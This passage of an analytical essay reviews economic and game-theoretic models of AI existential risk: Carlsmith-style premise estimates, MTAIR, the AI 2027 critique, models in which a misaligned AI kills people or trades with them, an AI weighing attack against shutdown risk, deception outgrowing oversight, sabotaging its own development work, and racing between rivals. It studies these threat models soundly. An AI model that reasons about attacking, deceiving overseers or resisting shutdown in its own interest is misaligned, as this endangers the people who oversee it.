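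A single change can take it to zero, though. A sceptic needs one very low number, while a pessimist has to raise several at once. Some risk proponents think this form of argument is biased towards small answers for that reason. Mowshowitz, for instance, believes that it is survival that needs many things to go right. Suppose there are six requirements and each has a 65 percent chance of being met:

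0.65⁶ ≈ 0.075

The chance of catastrophe is 7.5 percent if the listed conditions are requirements for catastrophe, but 92.5 percent if they are requirements for survival. The most important choice is therefore which outcome to list requirements for, and whoever draws up the list makes it before putting in any numbers.

The Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project turned Carlsmith's premises into an interactive program, described in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. Users set each probability with a slider and compare their answer with those of the safety researchers Open Philanthropy had asked to review Carlsmith's report. The reviewers' median was 9.15 percent. A curve fitted to their answers puts about a tenth of experts above 17 percent and a twentieth above 27 percent. Some reviewers left some answers blank because they did not accept Carlsmith's way of dividing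 up the question. The project's modellers found the spread remarkable because two AI experts may give probabilities of 15 and 80 percent for the same event, while two meteorologists forecasting rain rarely differ that much.

Users can also mix in an "outside view", such as a comparison with past technologies, and decide how much weight to give it, though nobody knows how to measure the right weight. If a user thinks the outside view alone would justify 30 percent, a simple weighted average gives a combined risk of about 14 percent when Carlsmith's premises count three times as much as the outside view, and about 20 percent when the two count equally.

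The modellers' best argument for a formal model comes from a dispute about oil platforms off Santa Barbara, California. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies had been deadlocked for decades over how to decommission them. Once they had a shared model, 20 of 22 organisations agreed on the same plan. A shared model of AI risk could likewise help two people find out which premise they disagree about. But it could not settle the disagreement, because nobody can inspect a misaligned superintelligence the way they can inspect an oil platform.

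As several forum users pointed out, economists would still want to derive such numbers from the goals of AI companies, regulators, thieves and the AIs themselves. In MTAIR's program, the chance that people stop a misaligned AI is simply a number that somebody types in. (Closer to what economists had in mind were Charles Jones's growth model and a Walrasian model from around January 2024, in which prices balance supply and demand between humans and AIs.)

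### The prediction market and the simulation

A user of Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, opened a market on whether Cowen would publicly acknowledge by 15 October 2023 that somebody had developed an actual mathematical model of existential risk from AI. When MTAIR's article appeared, one reader suggested that it might qualify. But a month after the deadline, Cowen was still complaining in his Advisor Perspectives column that the research was missing, so he had presumably not acknowledged such a model in time.

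A commenter on *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* built a small simulation and sent it to Cowen. In the simulation, alignment first improves, then collapses once the AI's skill at deception outgrows people's capacity to oversee it. The commenter thought it far too simple to be strong evidence, and reports that Cowen agreed it was cool but not actual evidence.

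Cowen was right about that. In a simulation of this kind, the assumptions about growth rates largely determine the result. Say that the AI's skill at deception starts at a tenth of people's capacity for oversight and that the two grow by 40 and 10 percent a year. Deception overtakes oversight after

log(10) / log(1.4 / 1.1) ≈ 9.5 years

If the two growth rates are swapped, it never does. Still, researchers can work out from this what to measure, which they can't do from the sentence "AI may learn to deceive us." They can test how often today's models deceive people and how often overseers catch them, although nobody knows whether the trend would carry over to much more capable systems.

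### Whether the demand is fair

Another commenter on the same post thought any mathematical model at this stage would be a "pretense of knowledge". The phrase comes from Friedrich Hayek's 1974 Nobel lecture, in which he criticised fellow economists for imitating the physical sciences and attending only to what they could measure. The objection is awkward for Cowen because his own March essay relied on much the same idea.

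The demand is also one-sided, because Cowen has no model in which going ahead with AI turns out well. In the November column he acknowledged that there is no scientific way to measure whether AI raises or lowers total risk, then said he would opt for more intelligence rather than less. In May he had listed the beliefs behind his optimism, including that decentralised societies are fairly robust and that intellectuals easily talk themselves into doom, and conceded that the whole debate was still largely about such prior beliefs. He could reply that whoever wants to stop a major technology bears the burden of proof, but that policy rule is not evidence that AI is safe.

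Some defenders of MTAIR's program compared AI with nuclear war. Physicists can model how a warhead works, but nobody has an equation for whether Iran's leaders will build one. Governments consult specialists and run war games instead, and hardly anyone concludes from the lack of an equation that the danger is imaginary.

The comparison is a good one, but it only partly supports the people who made it, because economists have modelled part of the problem of nuclear war. Thomas Schelling, who later won a Nobel prize, used game theory to work out when an enemy will believe a threat of retaliation, and why a country that fears a surprise attack may decide to strike first. He could not calculate the probability of war this way, but his reasoning helped governments see that missiles an enemy can destroy on the ground make war more likely. A model of AI catastrophe could be just as useful without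 producing a p(doom), which seems the strongest reason for wanting one.

### How far climate models meet the standard

Cowen's comparison with climate change works best for the physics. A climate model divides the atmosphere and oceans into cells and applies the laws of motion and energy to each. The cells are too big to represent individual clouds, so modellers add simplified rules for clouds and tune them to measurements, such as the balance between the sunlight the Earth absorbs and the heat it gives off. They can then test the model against measurements they didn't use for tuning. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, James Hansen and his colleagues at NASA predicted that the haze would cool the world by about half a degree Celsius, and it did. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 old projections of global warming with the warming that followed. Fourteen were consistent with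 it after they corrected for the actual amounts of greenhouse gas and other pollution.

Even here one important number has stayed uncertain for a long time. In the simplest summary,

eventual warming = *S* × log₂(*C* / *C*₀)

where *C* / *C*₀ is the concentration of carbon dioxide relative to its level before industry, and *S* is the warming from one doubling. In 1979 a committee of American scientists put *S* between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees. In 2021 the UN's climate panel gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4.

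Deciding what to do about the warming also requires knowing how much harm it causes, and economists have much less data on that. On Nordhaus's smooth damage curve, the world loses about 2 percent of its output at 3 degrees of warming and 8.5 percent at 6 degrees. The economist Martin Weitzman proposed another curve, on which the losses are about 3 percent at 3 degrees and 50 percent at 6. The two curves are nearly the same in the range where economists have some evidence, but nobody has observed an economy in a world 6 degrees warmer.

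Economists also disagree about how much the future should count. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government discounted future well-being only for the risk of extinction, which it put at 0.1 percent a year. Nordhaus used a rate of time preference of 1.5 percent a year. Well-being a century from now counts about 90 percent as much as today's under Stern's assumption and less than a quarter as much under Nordhaus's, and climate measurements cannot show which assumption is right.

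In 2013 the economist Robert Pindyck concluded that climate-economy models were close to useless for policy. He argued that a modeller could get almost any result by choosing the discount rate and the damage curve, and could learn nothing from the models about the chance of a climate catastrophe, which mattered most. The COVID models that Cowen mentioned had a similar weakness. Epidemiologists can calculate how a virus will spread if they know how often people meet, but they had to guess how people would change their behaviour once they were frightened.

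The climate literature meets Cowen's standard for the amount of warming but falls well short of it for catastrophe, the part that resembles AI risk. Pindyck's complaint applies even more strongly to AI, which has no equivalent of the physics. Still, Weitzman could answer Nordhaus with a different curve only because Nordhaus had published one, and anyone can now see that they disagree about what happens beyond 3 degrees.

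### Peer review and *AI 2027*

A group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, together with a statistical model of how soon this might happen. A blogger who writes as titotal then wrote a detailed critique of the model. In June 2025, Marginal Revolution's *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025) quoted the critique, and Cowen called the episode a vindication of his view that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling".

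The worst of the problems concerned the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The forecasters gave about a 40 percent probability to a curve on which each doubling of that length takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less. All the doublings together, however many there are, then take

4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

The curve therefore reaches infinity in just over three years, whether the AI starts with tasks that take a person an hour or a nanosecond. Titotal also found that a simple curve with three parameters fitted the past data equally well but gave drastically different predictions.

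A good referee would probably have caught these faults before publication, which counts in favour of peer review because many people who read the story will never see the critique. But *AI 2027* already had a formal model, and titotal could find the faults because the forecasters had made it public. The model was also about when powerful AI would arrive, so its faults are no evidence about whether such AI would be misaligned.

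Journals miss serious errors too. In 2024 *Nature* published an estimate that climate change would cut world income by 19 percent within about 25 years. Other economists later found that faulty data for one country, Uzbekistan, had a large effect on the results, and the paper was retracted in December 2025. As with *AI 2027*, readers with access to the data found the fault.

Authors who write about AI catastrophe can also struggle to get their papers refereed. Growiec and Prettner's "The Economics of p(doom)" is the kind of paper Cowen had been asking for. Growiec says that it was well received at conferences and seminars, but that journals rejected it seven times without sending it out for review. The editors may have had good reasons, but these rejections don't provide the scrutiny from referees that Cowen wants.

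## Models of whether a powerful AI would kill people or trade with them

In early 2024 a blogger who works on AI safety answered Cowen's call for a formal model with one that economists would recognise. It starts from an exchange economy, in which people own various goods, nobody produces anything, and everyone trades at prices that make supply equal demand. Economists call such a model Walrasian, after the nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras. The blogger made one of the traders a superintelligent AI and gave it a choice before the market opens. If it chooses *k* = 0, it trades like everyone else. If it chooses *k* = 1, it kills the others and takes what they own. Its budget is

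value of its own goods + *k* × value of everyone else's goods

Suppose the only goods are computer chips and electricity. The AI owns 8 chips and 2 units of electricity, people own 2 chips and 8 units, and each side's utility is √(chips × electricity). Without trade, each side gets √16 = 4. The two goods are equally plentiful, so they trade one for one, and each side ends up with 5 of each and a utility of 5. If the AI kills everyone and takes their goods, it has 10 of each and a utility of 10.

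The result would be the same with other numbers, because taking other people's goods increases the AI's budget at any prices, and the model assumes that more is always better. An AI that could get everything it wanted by trading would have no reason to kill, but that assumption rules out such an AI as long as people own anything.

The blogger admitted that adding *k* felt almost like cheating. Most economic models leave out murder because they assume that nobody can get away with it. The model was meant to make sceptics say which of its assumptions they reject. It assumes that killing is free and always succeeds, and that there are as many goods when people are dead as when they are alive.

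### When trade becomes the better choice

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *p*, and the AI loses everything if it fails. Attacking is then worth 10*p* and trading is worth 5, so the AI trades unless its chance of success is above 50 percent. A more cautious AI needs better odds. If it values outcomes by the square root of these numbers, it needs a chance above 71 percent, and with logarithmic utility (γ = 1) it never risks losing everything.

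But trading may also be risky. If the AI expects a 40 percent chance that people will shut it down however well it behaves, trading is worth only 3, and attacking is better if its chance of success is above 30 percent. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the law makes this problem worse by treating AI systems as property. A company owns everything its AI earns and may delete the AI at will, and the government would help it do so. In the example, an AI that can't legally own or sell anything gets 0 from peace, so it does better by attacking if it has any chance of success. People, in turn, have reason to shut down a misaligned AI before it acts. Each side therefore does better by attacking whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

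Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs basic private-law rights, such as owning property and making contracts, so that they have something to lose. In the example, this raises the value of peace from 0 to 5. They acknowledge that catastrophic conflict could still arise in many ways. They also limit the argument to AIs of moderate power, because a much stronger one might need nothing from people and have no reason to fear them.

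War also destroys goods. If the attack always succeeds but destroys a share *d* of all goods, the AI keeps 10(1 − *d*), so it prefers to trade if *d* is greater than one half. If the attack can also fail, the AI attacks only if *p*(1 − *d*) is greater than one half.

If killing is free and certain again, but only people can run the power stations that supply their 8 units of electricity, people survive. Killing them would leave the AI with 10 chips and its own 2 units of electricity, which gives it √20, or about 4.5, while trade gives it 5. But if the AI could keep just half a unit of the 8 running without people, killing them would be as good as trading. People are safer if chips are useless without an equal amount of electricity, because the AI would then have to keep 3 of the 8 units running for killing to be as good as trading. In either case, people's survival depends on whether machines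 can run the power stations. Machines may become able to do so long after AI outperforms people at science, or quite soon.

### Bargains and why they fail

The AI and the people in this example can only trade at market prices. In practice, people could also offer the AI a larger share in return for not attacking. Suppose the AI has an 80 percent chance of winning a war that destroys 30 percent of the total of 10. It expects 5.6 from fighting, more than the 5 it gets from trade, so it attacks. But people expect only 1.4 from the war, so any division that gives the AI between 5.6 and 8.6 is better for both sides than fighting.

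Political scientists use this reasoning to explain why most conflicts between countries never become wars. Goldstein applies it to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, but he is pessimistic because the problems that usually make such bargains fail seem especially likely between people and AIs.

Disagreement about who would win can prevent a deal. If the AI puts its chance of winning at 90 percent, it will not accept less than 6.3. If people put the AI's chance at 30 percent, they expect 4.9 from war and will not give up more than 5.1, so there is no deal. Such disagreements are likely because nobody has fought this kind of war, and an AI's score on a multiple-choice test is a poor guide to how well it would fight.

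Bargains can also fail when both sides agree about the odds of winning a war but expect them to change. Suppose people and an AI have 10 units to divide every year for eleven years. A war destroys 30 percent of the units from then on, and the winner gets the rest. The AI's chance of winning is 30 percent now and will be 90 percent from next year. If people attack now, they expect 0.7 × 0.7 × 110 = 53.9 units. If they wait, they can get at most all 10 units this year and 3.7 in each later year, or 47 in total, since the AI could by then expect 6.3 units a year from fighting. They attack first because the AI cannot commit to being generous once it is stronger. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 for much the same reason.

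Goldstein also worries about how such a war would end. Countries at war often limit the fighting by respecting borders or sparing civilians. An AI may have no territory or civilians, which would make similar limits harder to agree on. His model is not useful if the AI is vastly stronger, just as it would not be useful for studying people who step on anthills.

### Why comparative advantage is not enough

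One reader of the Walrasian model suggested adding production, because people might have a comparative advantage in making something the AI wants. Comparative advantage means that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still gains by hiring one, because typing would take time away from surgery. Similarly, an AI that could do anything better than people might leave them the simpler jobs.

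The principle of comparative advantage shows that a surgeon and a secretary do better by trading than by leaving each other alone. It does not compare trade with killing the secretary and using the office for something else. It also doesn't guarantee a wage high enough to live on. The surgeon has limited hours, but an AI can copy itself, so the cost of a copy limits what people can earn, as in Hanson's em economy. If a copy costs $5 a day and a person needs $10 a day for food, the person can still find work at $4 but will starve without other income.

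This can happen without violence. Horses could still pull ploughs after farmers bought tractors, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960, because the land that fed them had become more valuable for other uses. Unlike horses, people own land and shares and can vote, which may protect them better than their skills do. But that protection depends on whether the AI respects property, which is the point in dispute.

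### A superintelligence that taxes people

Most economists who write about AI and extinction take the risk as given and ask how much growth would justify it. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) instead asks when a misaligned superintelligence would have reason to harm people. The AI in the model gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc to make paperclips, but people own the zinc. Thompson then weakens people's position step by step.

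At first, governments can punish the AI for stealing by fining it, cutting its electricity or taking away its internet access. The AI trades if it believes they will punish theft, and they will if doing so leaves them better off than tolerating it.

In the next game, the AI is too strong to punish, but there are other AIs like it, and people can move some of their production to a rival's territory. The AI can take everything now and drive people away, or "skim" a smaller amount each year. Thompson then removes the rivals, so people can't leave. If the AI takes everything, though, they have no reason to produce much the next year, so it can do better by taxing them. Thompson borrows this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a secure hold on a country benefits from its prosperity.

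Both games lead to the same condition. Let *S* be what the AI gets by taking everything in the first year, *s* what it gets in each later year after doing so, and *T* what it gets each year by taking only part. If *b* is the value it puts on a unit of zinc next year compared with one today, it prefers to take only part when

*b* ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*)

For example, if *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, *b* must be at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough because it has no natural lifespan. Some safety researchers have proposed designing AIs to care only about the near future, but Thompson warns that this could make a powerful AI more destructive.

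In the last game, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People respond by producing just enough to live on, so there is nothing worth stealing. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance. Thompson takes this idea from a study of how villagers in west central Africa dealt with bandits before colonial rule. The AI agrees to pay if zinc delivered later is still worth more to it than leaving people alone. If the trade is worth 20 and ignoring people is worth 15, the AI must value later goods at least three-quarters as much as present ones.

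Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is impatient. But the AI in these games can only trade with people, take from them or ignore them. Giving it the option of replacing them can reverse the conclusion about patience. Suppose that in the example above the AI can take the 100, spend 200 on machines, and get 90 a year from the following year by using the land and energy that people now use.

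| Value of next year's zinc (*b*) | Tax people forever | Take everything, keep no machines | Replace people with machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 110 | −10 |
| 0.7 | 133 | 123 | 110 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 190 | 710 |

The AI taxes people only when *b* is between about 0.67 and 0.74. Above that range, it is patient enough to invest in doing without them. Thompson would presumably reply by citing comparative advantage, since the paper argues that an AI has better uses for its computing power than making zinc. That argument depends on computing power staying scarce.

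The threat to stop producing is also weaker than it looks, because millions of people would have to keep to it and an AI that strong could force them to work. Thompson accepts that the AI might enslave people but argues that a patient owner would at least feed them, educate them and look after their health. Permanent enslavement would still be an existential catastrophe, so this argument is much better evidence against extinction than against catastrophe.

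### Gans on an AI that fears its own successor

Cowen was wrong when he said in May 2023 that nobody had produced a single model. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, had written in a 2017 blog post, *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?*, that the argument for doom "should be capable of formalisation", and had then formalised it. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans 2018) starts from a "jungle economy", a model in which the strong take what they want from the weak. If an AI that wants ever more paperclips is stronger than everyone else, it ends up with everything, as in the Walrasian model six years later.

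Gans then asks how the AI would become so strong. If people are lined up from weakest to strongest, the AI can rob the weakest and use the proceeds to become strong enough to rob the next. It can continue until it has robbed them all, as long as each person owns more than the extra strength costs.

The paper's reassuring conclusion depends on two further assumptions: that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that it needs one that specialises in power to become powerful. But a power-seeking AI would be stronger than the paperclip AI that switched it on, and would take its resources too. The paperclip AI would end up with no paperclips, so it leaves the power-seeking AI switched off. It can safely use AIs that do research, because they face the same problem and will not create a power-seeking AI either. It therefore has to get its resources by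 trade, and nobody is worse off.

Critics on LessWrong replied in *AI and the paperclip problem* that an AI could copy its own goal into its successor, which should be easier than writing down human values. The AI might also gamble on improving itself. If it cares only about the expected number of paperclips, and can make a million in a factory or 10^15 after successfully improving itself, it should try at any chance of success above one in a billion. Someone else pointed out that an AI's goal may not sit in separate code that it can copy. That weakens the first objection to Gans's argument but doesn't address the second.

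Gans acknowledges that the danger returns if an AI can improve itself and keep its original goals, and says that his paper cannot settle whether an AI can do both. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) also questions whether capable, goal-seeking systems would naturally try to improve themselves. Even if both are right, AI companies still want better models and already use AI to build them. A reluctant AI would slow this down only if it refused to help or did the work badly on purpose. *AI & Society* published Gans's paper in 2026, eight years after he released it.

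### Why rivals may race although everyone would lose

In the models so far, the AI decides what to do. In Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the decision belongs to two rivals, such as the United States and China, that are each about to deploy a very powerful AI. The AI turns out safe with probability π, and whoever deploys it first then gets a prize worth *V*. Otherwise both sides suffer a loss *D*. Deployment costs *I*. If the winner takes the whole prize, the expected payoffs are

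first to deploy: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

the other side: −(1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels when a country compares going first with going second. Suppose π is 0.8, *V* is 100, *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10. Going first is then worth −130 and going second −200. Both countries would be better off if nobody deployed, but each prefers going first to going second. If *D* doubles to 2,000, the payoffs fall to −330 and −400, and going first is still better by 70.

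Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". With these numbers it runs from 12.5 to 262.5, or to 512.5 if *D* doubles. A worse catastrophe therefore makes more races irrational for the world without giving either side a reason to stop. Tan also concludes that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

These results depend on the rival being certain to deploy if you wait. Cowen made the same assumption about China. If the rival instead deploys with probability *q* and otherwise nobody does, waiting is worth −200*q* in the original example, so it is better than going first whenever *q* is below 65 percent. With the larger catastrophe, the threshold rises to 82.5 percent, so a greater shared danger does give each side more reason to wait.

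The size of the prize then determines what kind of game the rivals are playing.

| Prize *V* | Best choice for each rival |
|---|---|
| Below 12.5 | Wait, even if the other deploys |
| 12.5 to 262.5 | Wait if the other will wait, and otherwise deploy first |
| 262.5 to 512.5 | Deploy first whatever the other does, although the two lose on average between them |
| Above 512.5 | Deploy first, and the two gain on average between them |

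Throughout Tan's suicide region, then, both sides would wait if they could trust each other. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe the race to superintelligence as this kind of trust dilemma and conclude that countries have good reason to cooperate. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that cooperation can be stable when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, thinks that adding existential risk to a race model could create the conditions for cooperation, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium. Tan answers that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race starts, whereas in his model the race is already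 under way. That is a fair distinction, but his model cannot show whether a rival would still stop, which intelligence agencies and diplomats would have to judge.

The two sides find it harder to trust each other if each thinks its own AI is safer. If a country puts its own chance of success at 80 percent and its rival's at 70, going second is worth −300 instead of −200, and going first looks better by 170 instead of 70. Here a larger *D* speeds up the race, because a country that is more afraid of a catastrophe is also more afraid of letting its rival go first.

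Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. A regulator could make developers deposit money that they lose if they deploy an AI without an independent safety certificate. To make them as careful as the two countries together would want, the deposit has to be 2*D*, twice each side's loss from the catastrophe. Tan concedes that no company or government could pay that if the catastrophe is global ruin. Smaller deposits would still help a little. The rivals could also agree to share the prize, but they would have to split it almost equally. In the example, promising the loser a quarter of the prize only raises the point at which they race from 12.5 to 25. To raise it to 512.5, the loser must get 49 percent.

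Inspections could also help by showing a country that its rival is years away from deployment, leaving time for more safety work. But Tan warns that they might also reveal that a rival is about to deploy, and so prompt the country to rush.

These models address different premises of the argument for catastrophe. The Walrasian model and Thompson's later games assume all four and examine whether people who have lost control would also die. Thompson's sanctions game and the work of Goldstein and Salib concern the fourth premise, that nobody stops the AI, because they deal with systems that people can still resist. Gans challenges the third, that a misaligned AI gains the means to take control. Tan's model supports the first by explaining why someone would build and release a dangerous system. None of the models derives the second premise, that the AI is misaligned. Most assume it, and in Tan's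 model the user supplies its probability.

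## Models that weigh economic growth against extinction risk

A draft of Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) appeared four months after Cowen complained that there was no model of AI catastrophe. Jones assumes some chance that AI will kill people, without explaining how, and asks how much growth would make that chance worth taking. Most later economists have done the same.

### How long to run the AI

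In Jones's simplest model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g* but brings an extinction hazard of δ a year, and society chooses the number of years *T* for which to run it. If today's consumption is 1, running the AI for *T* years raises it to *e*^(*gT*), and humanity survives with probability *e*^(−δ*T*). To keep the mathematics short, Jones lets all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. The survivors then consume the same amount forever, so society should choose *T* to maximise

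*e*^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*e*^(*gT*))

where *u* is the utility of a year's consumption and death counts as zero.

One more year of AI raises consumption *c* by a fraction *g*, which is worth *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the value of an extra dollar. It also brings a chance δ of losing *u*(*c*). Society should therefore stop when the two are equal, which happens at

*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g* / δ

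The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Population and time preference cancel because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times what an average American consumes in a year. Jones sets *g* at 10 percent, five times the usual American growth rate, and δ at 1 percent. The right side is then 10, which is more than six, so society should start the AI and keep it running until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

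How long that takes depends on γ. With γ = 1, the utility function that matches today's value of six is *u* = 6 + log(*c*), and a year of life is worth 6 + log(*c*) years of consumption. That value reaches 10 when log(*c*) is 4, when people are 55 times richer. The AI runs for 40 years, and the chance of extinction is 1 − *e*^(−0.4), or 33 percent.

With γ = 2, the function is *u* = 7 − 1/*c*, and a year of life is worth 7*c* − 1. This reaches 10 when *c* is 11/7, so society stops after four and a half years. By then it is 57 percent richer and has run a 4 percent risk of extinction.

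| γ | Years of AI if δ = 1% | Consumption afterwards | Total extinction risk | Years of AI if δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% | 0 |

Every entry in the last column is zero because *g*/δ is 5 there, and a year of life is already worth more than that. With logarithmic utility, doubling the hazard reduces society's use of AI from forty years to none. Jones calls both hazards "completely made up", so the table is useful only for showing what the answer depends on.

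The acceptable risk also depends on how much a person consumes. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the average values a year of life at only 2.5 years' consumption and would run the AI even at a 2 percent hazard. People in poor countries may therefore have good reason to want AI that people in rich countries would refuse.

### Why even infinite wealth is worth little risk

A second model in *The A.I. Dilemma* replaces the yearly hazard with a one-time risk. When society adopts AI, everyone dies with some probability, and Jones calculates the highest probability society should accept. This lets him consider a singularity, in which consumption immediately becomes infinite.

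With γ = 2, infinite consumption raises utility only from 6 to 7, because the 1/*c* term can't fall below zero. If the only alternative were to stay at today's consumption, society should accept an extinction risk of at most one in seven. But consumption already grows by 2 percent a year without AI, and with Jones's discounting, that growth provides half of that gain. The limit therefore falls to one in fourteen, or 7.1 percent. If AI raises growth to 10 percent instead of causing a singularity, the limit is 4.9 percent, so infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk by only 2.2 percentage points more. With γ = 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, and society should take any risk short of certain death in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones reasonably finds that conclusion unappealing.

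Most estimates of γ are above 1, but economists derive them from ordinary decisions about work, saving and insurance. Nobody has observed how people value consumption 55 times higher than today's. Two formulas can produce similar results where there is evidence and very different results beyond it, as Nordhaus's and Weitzman's damage curves do.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, set a much stricter limit on extinction risk than Jones does. Their planner chooses between 1.75 percent growth with people in charge and faster growth, for example 30 percent, after an AI takeover. They argue that the faster growth requires handing over control, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. With time preference of 3 percent and γ = 1.5, the planner accepts the takeover only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent (misprinted in the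 text as 0.0028 percent). With γ = 1 the limit is 45 percent, and with γ = 2 it is about 1 in 87,000.

Growiec and Prettner's results differ from Jones's only partly because of utility curvature. They also require today's consumption to be about 47,000 times the level at which life is no better than death. On that assumption, a person who spends $47,000 a year would still find life worth living on $2 a year. With γ = 1.5, people today would already have 99.5 percent of all the well-being that consumption can ever provide, so even a growth explosion would add almost nothing.

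The result depends largely on this assumption, which is hard to defend. It makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, or $20 million for the person in the example. Jones's figure is six years of consumption, which would raise the limit in the same example from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. Growiec and Prettner's broader conclusion, that the world spends too little on AI safety, does not depend on such an extreme value of life.

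### Longer lives and the option of waiting

In his May 2023 Bloomberg column, Cowen wanted a cost-benefit analysis that counted the diseases AI might cure. Jones's second model does this, and the result supports Cowen's side. In the model's example, AI also halves the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which raises the average lifespan from 100 years to 200.

| γ | 10% growth, lives as now | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Infinite consumption, lives as now | Infinite consumption, lives twice as long |
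|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does. With time preference of 1 percent and a death rate of 1 percent, a constant stream of one unit of well-being a year is worth 1/0.02, or 50. If the death rate halves, it is worth 1/0.015, or about 67. A 75 percent chance of 67 is worth 50, so halving the death rate would offset a 25 percent risk of extinction even if nobody got richer.

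If AI does not lengthen lives, giving more weight to the future pushes the acceptable extinction risk towards zero, because so much future is at stake. If AI does lengthen lives, giving more weight to the future can raise the acceptable risk above 90 percent, because every later generation gains too. This second result depends partly on adding up the well-being of everyone alive, since longer lives also mean a larger population.

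A risk proponent should object that this model's only alternative to adopting AI is never having it. In the example with values of 50 and 67, suppose people could wait ten years and then adopt an AI that is certain to be safe. They would lose ten years of the longer lives, and waiting would be worth about 64. Adopting now is better only if the risk is below 4.5 percent. Someone who puts the risk at 20 percent should take the gamble if the choice is now or never, but should wait if ten years would remove the danger. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling.

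Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), study the case for delaying the adoption of a technology that might be harmful. Suppose a new technology is worth 100 if it is safe and −200 if it is harmful, and there is a 20 percent chance that it is harmful. Adopting it now is worth 40 on average, so it passes a simple cost-benefit test. But if waiting a year reduces the benefit by 10 and reveals whether the technology is harmful, then waiting and adopting it only if it is safe is worth 0.8 × 90, or 72.

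Their model has many sectors, so society can adopt the technology first where mistakes would do little damage, then more widely as it learns. Firms left to themselves adopt too fast because other people bear part of the harm. If the potential damage grows with the technology's productivity, it may be best to adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly.

All of this assumes that people learn about the danger before they are committed to the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman mainly consider misuse, which usually leaves survivors who can learn from it. Their argument also applies to misaligned AI if smaller failures come first, as Carlsmith expects, but not if an AI behaves well until it can take over.

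### When standing still is dangerous

Delay is safe in Jones's models because the risk comes only from using the new AI. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) start from a world that already has dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons. They assume that the yearly hazard depends on the level of technology, so a society that stops developing technology faces its present hazard every year and is certain to suffer a catastrophe eventually.

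Suppose a dangerous stage of technological development would last a century at today's pace of progress, with a hazard rate of 0.5 percent a year. The chance of catastrophe during that stage is 1 − *e*^(−0.5), or 39 percent. If progress is twice as fast and the hazard rate stays the same, the stage lasts 50 years and the chance falls to 22 percent.

This helps only if the world eventually becomes safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect that it will because richer people pay more for safety, since extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. The hazard first rises with technology and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve after Simon Kuznets, who proposed the same shape for inequality. In their main model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. In their simulation, the hazard today is 0.1 percent a year and humanity has about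 a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ahead ten years raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

The picture changes if inventing things is dangerous in itself. Let *s* be the speed of development relative to today's, and suppose the total hazard of crossing the stretch is

0.5/*s* + 0.125*s*

The first term is the risk from moving slowly, and the second is the risk from moving quickly. Total risk is lowest at twice today's speed, and moving four times as fast is no safer than keeping today's speed. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high.

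The result is about speeding up all technology together, including vaccines and safety methods, so it is not an argument for racing to build AI. The 2024 version states that the result is not an argument against regulation either. In the model, growth makes the world safer largely because it leads to strict rules sooner. The model also assumes that governments choose those rules well.

Their own estimate of today's hazard, 0.1 percent a year, suggests that ten more years at the present level of technology would carry about a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. A delay of that length would be justified on safety grounds alone if it lowered the risk from AI by more than one percentage point.

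### How much to spend on reducing the risk

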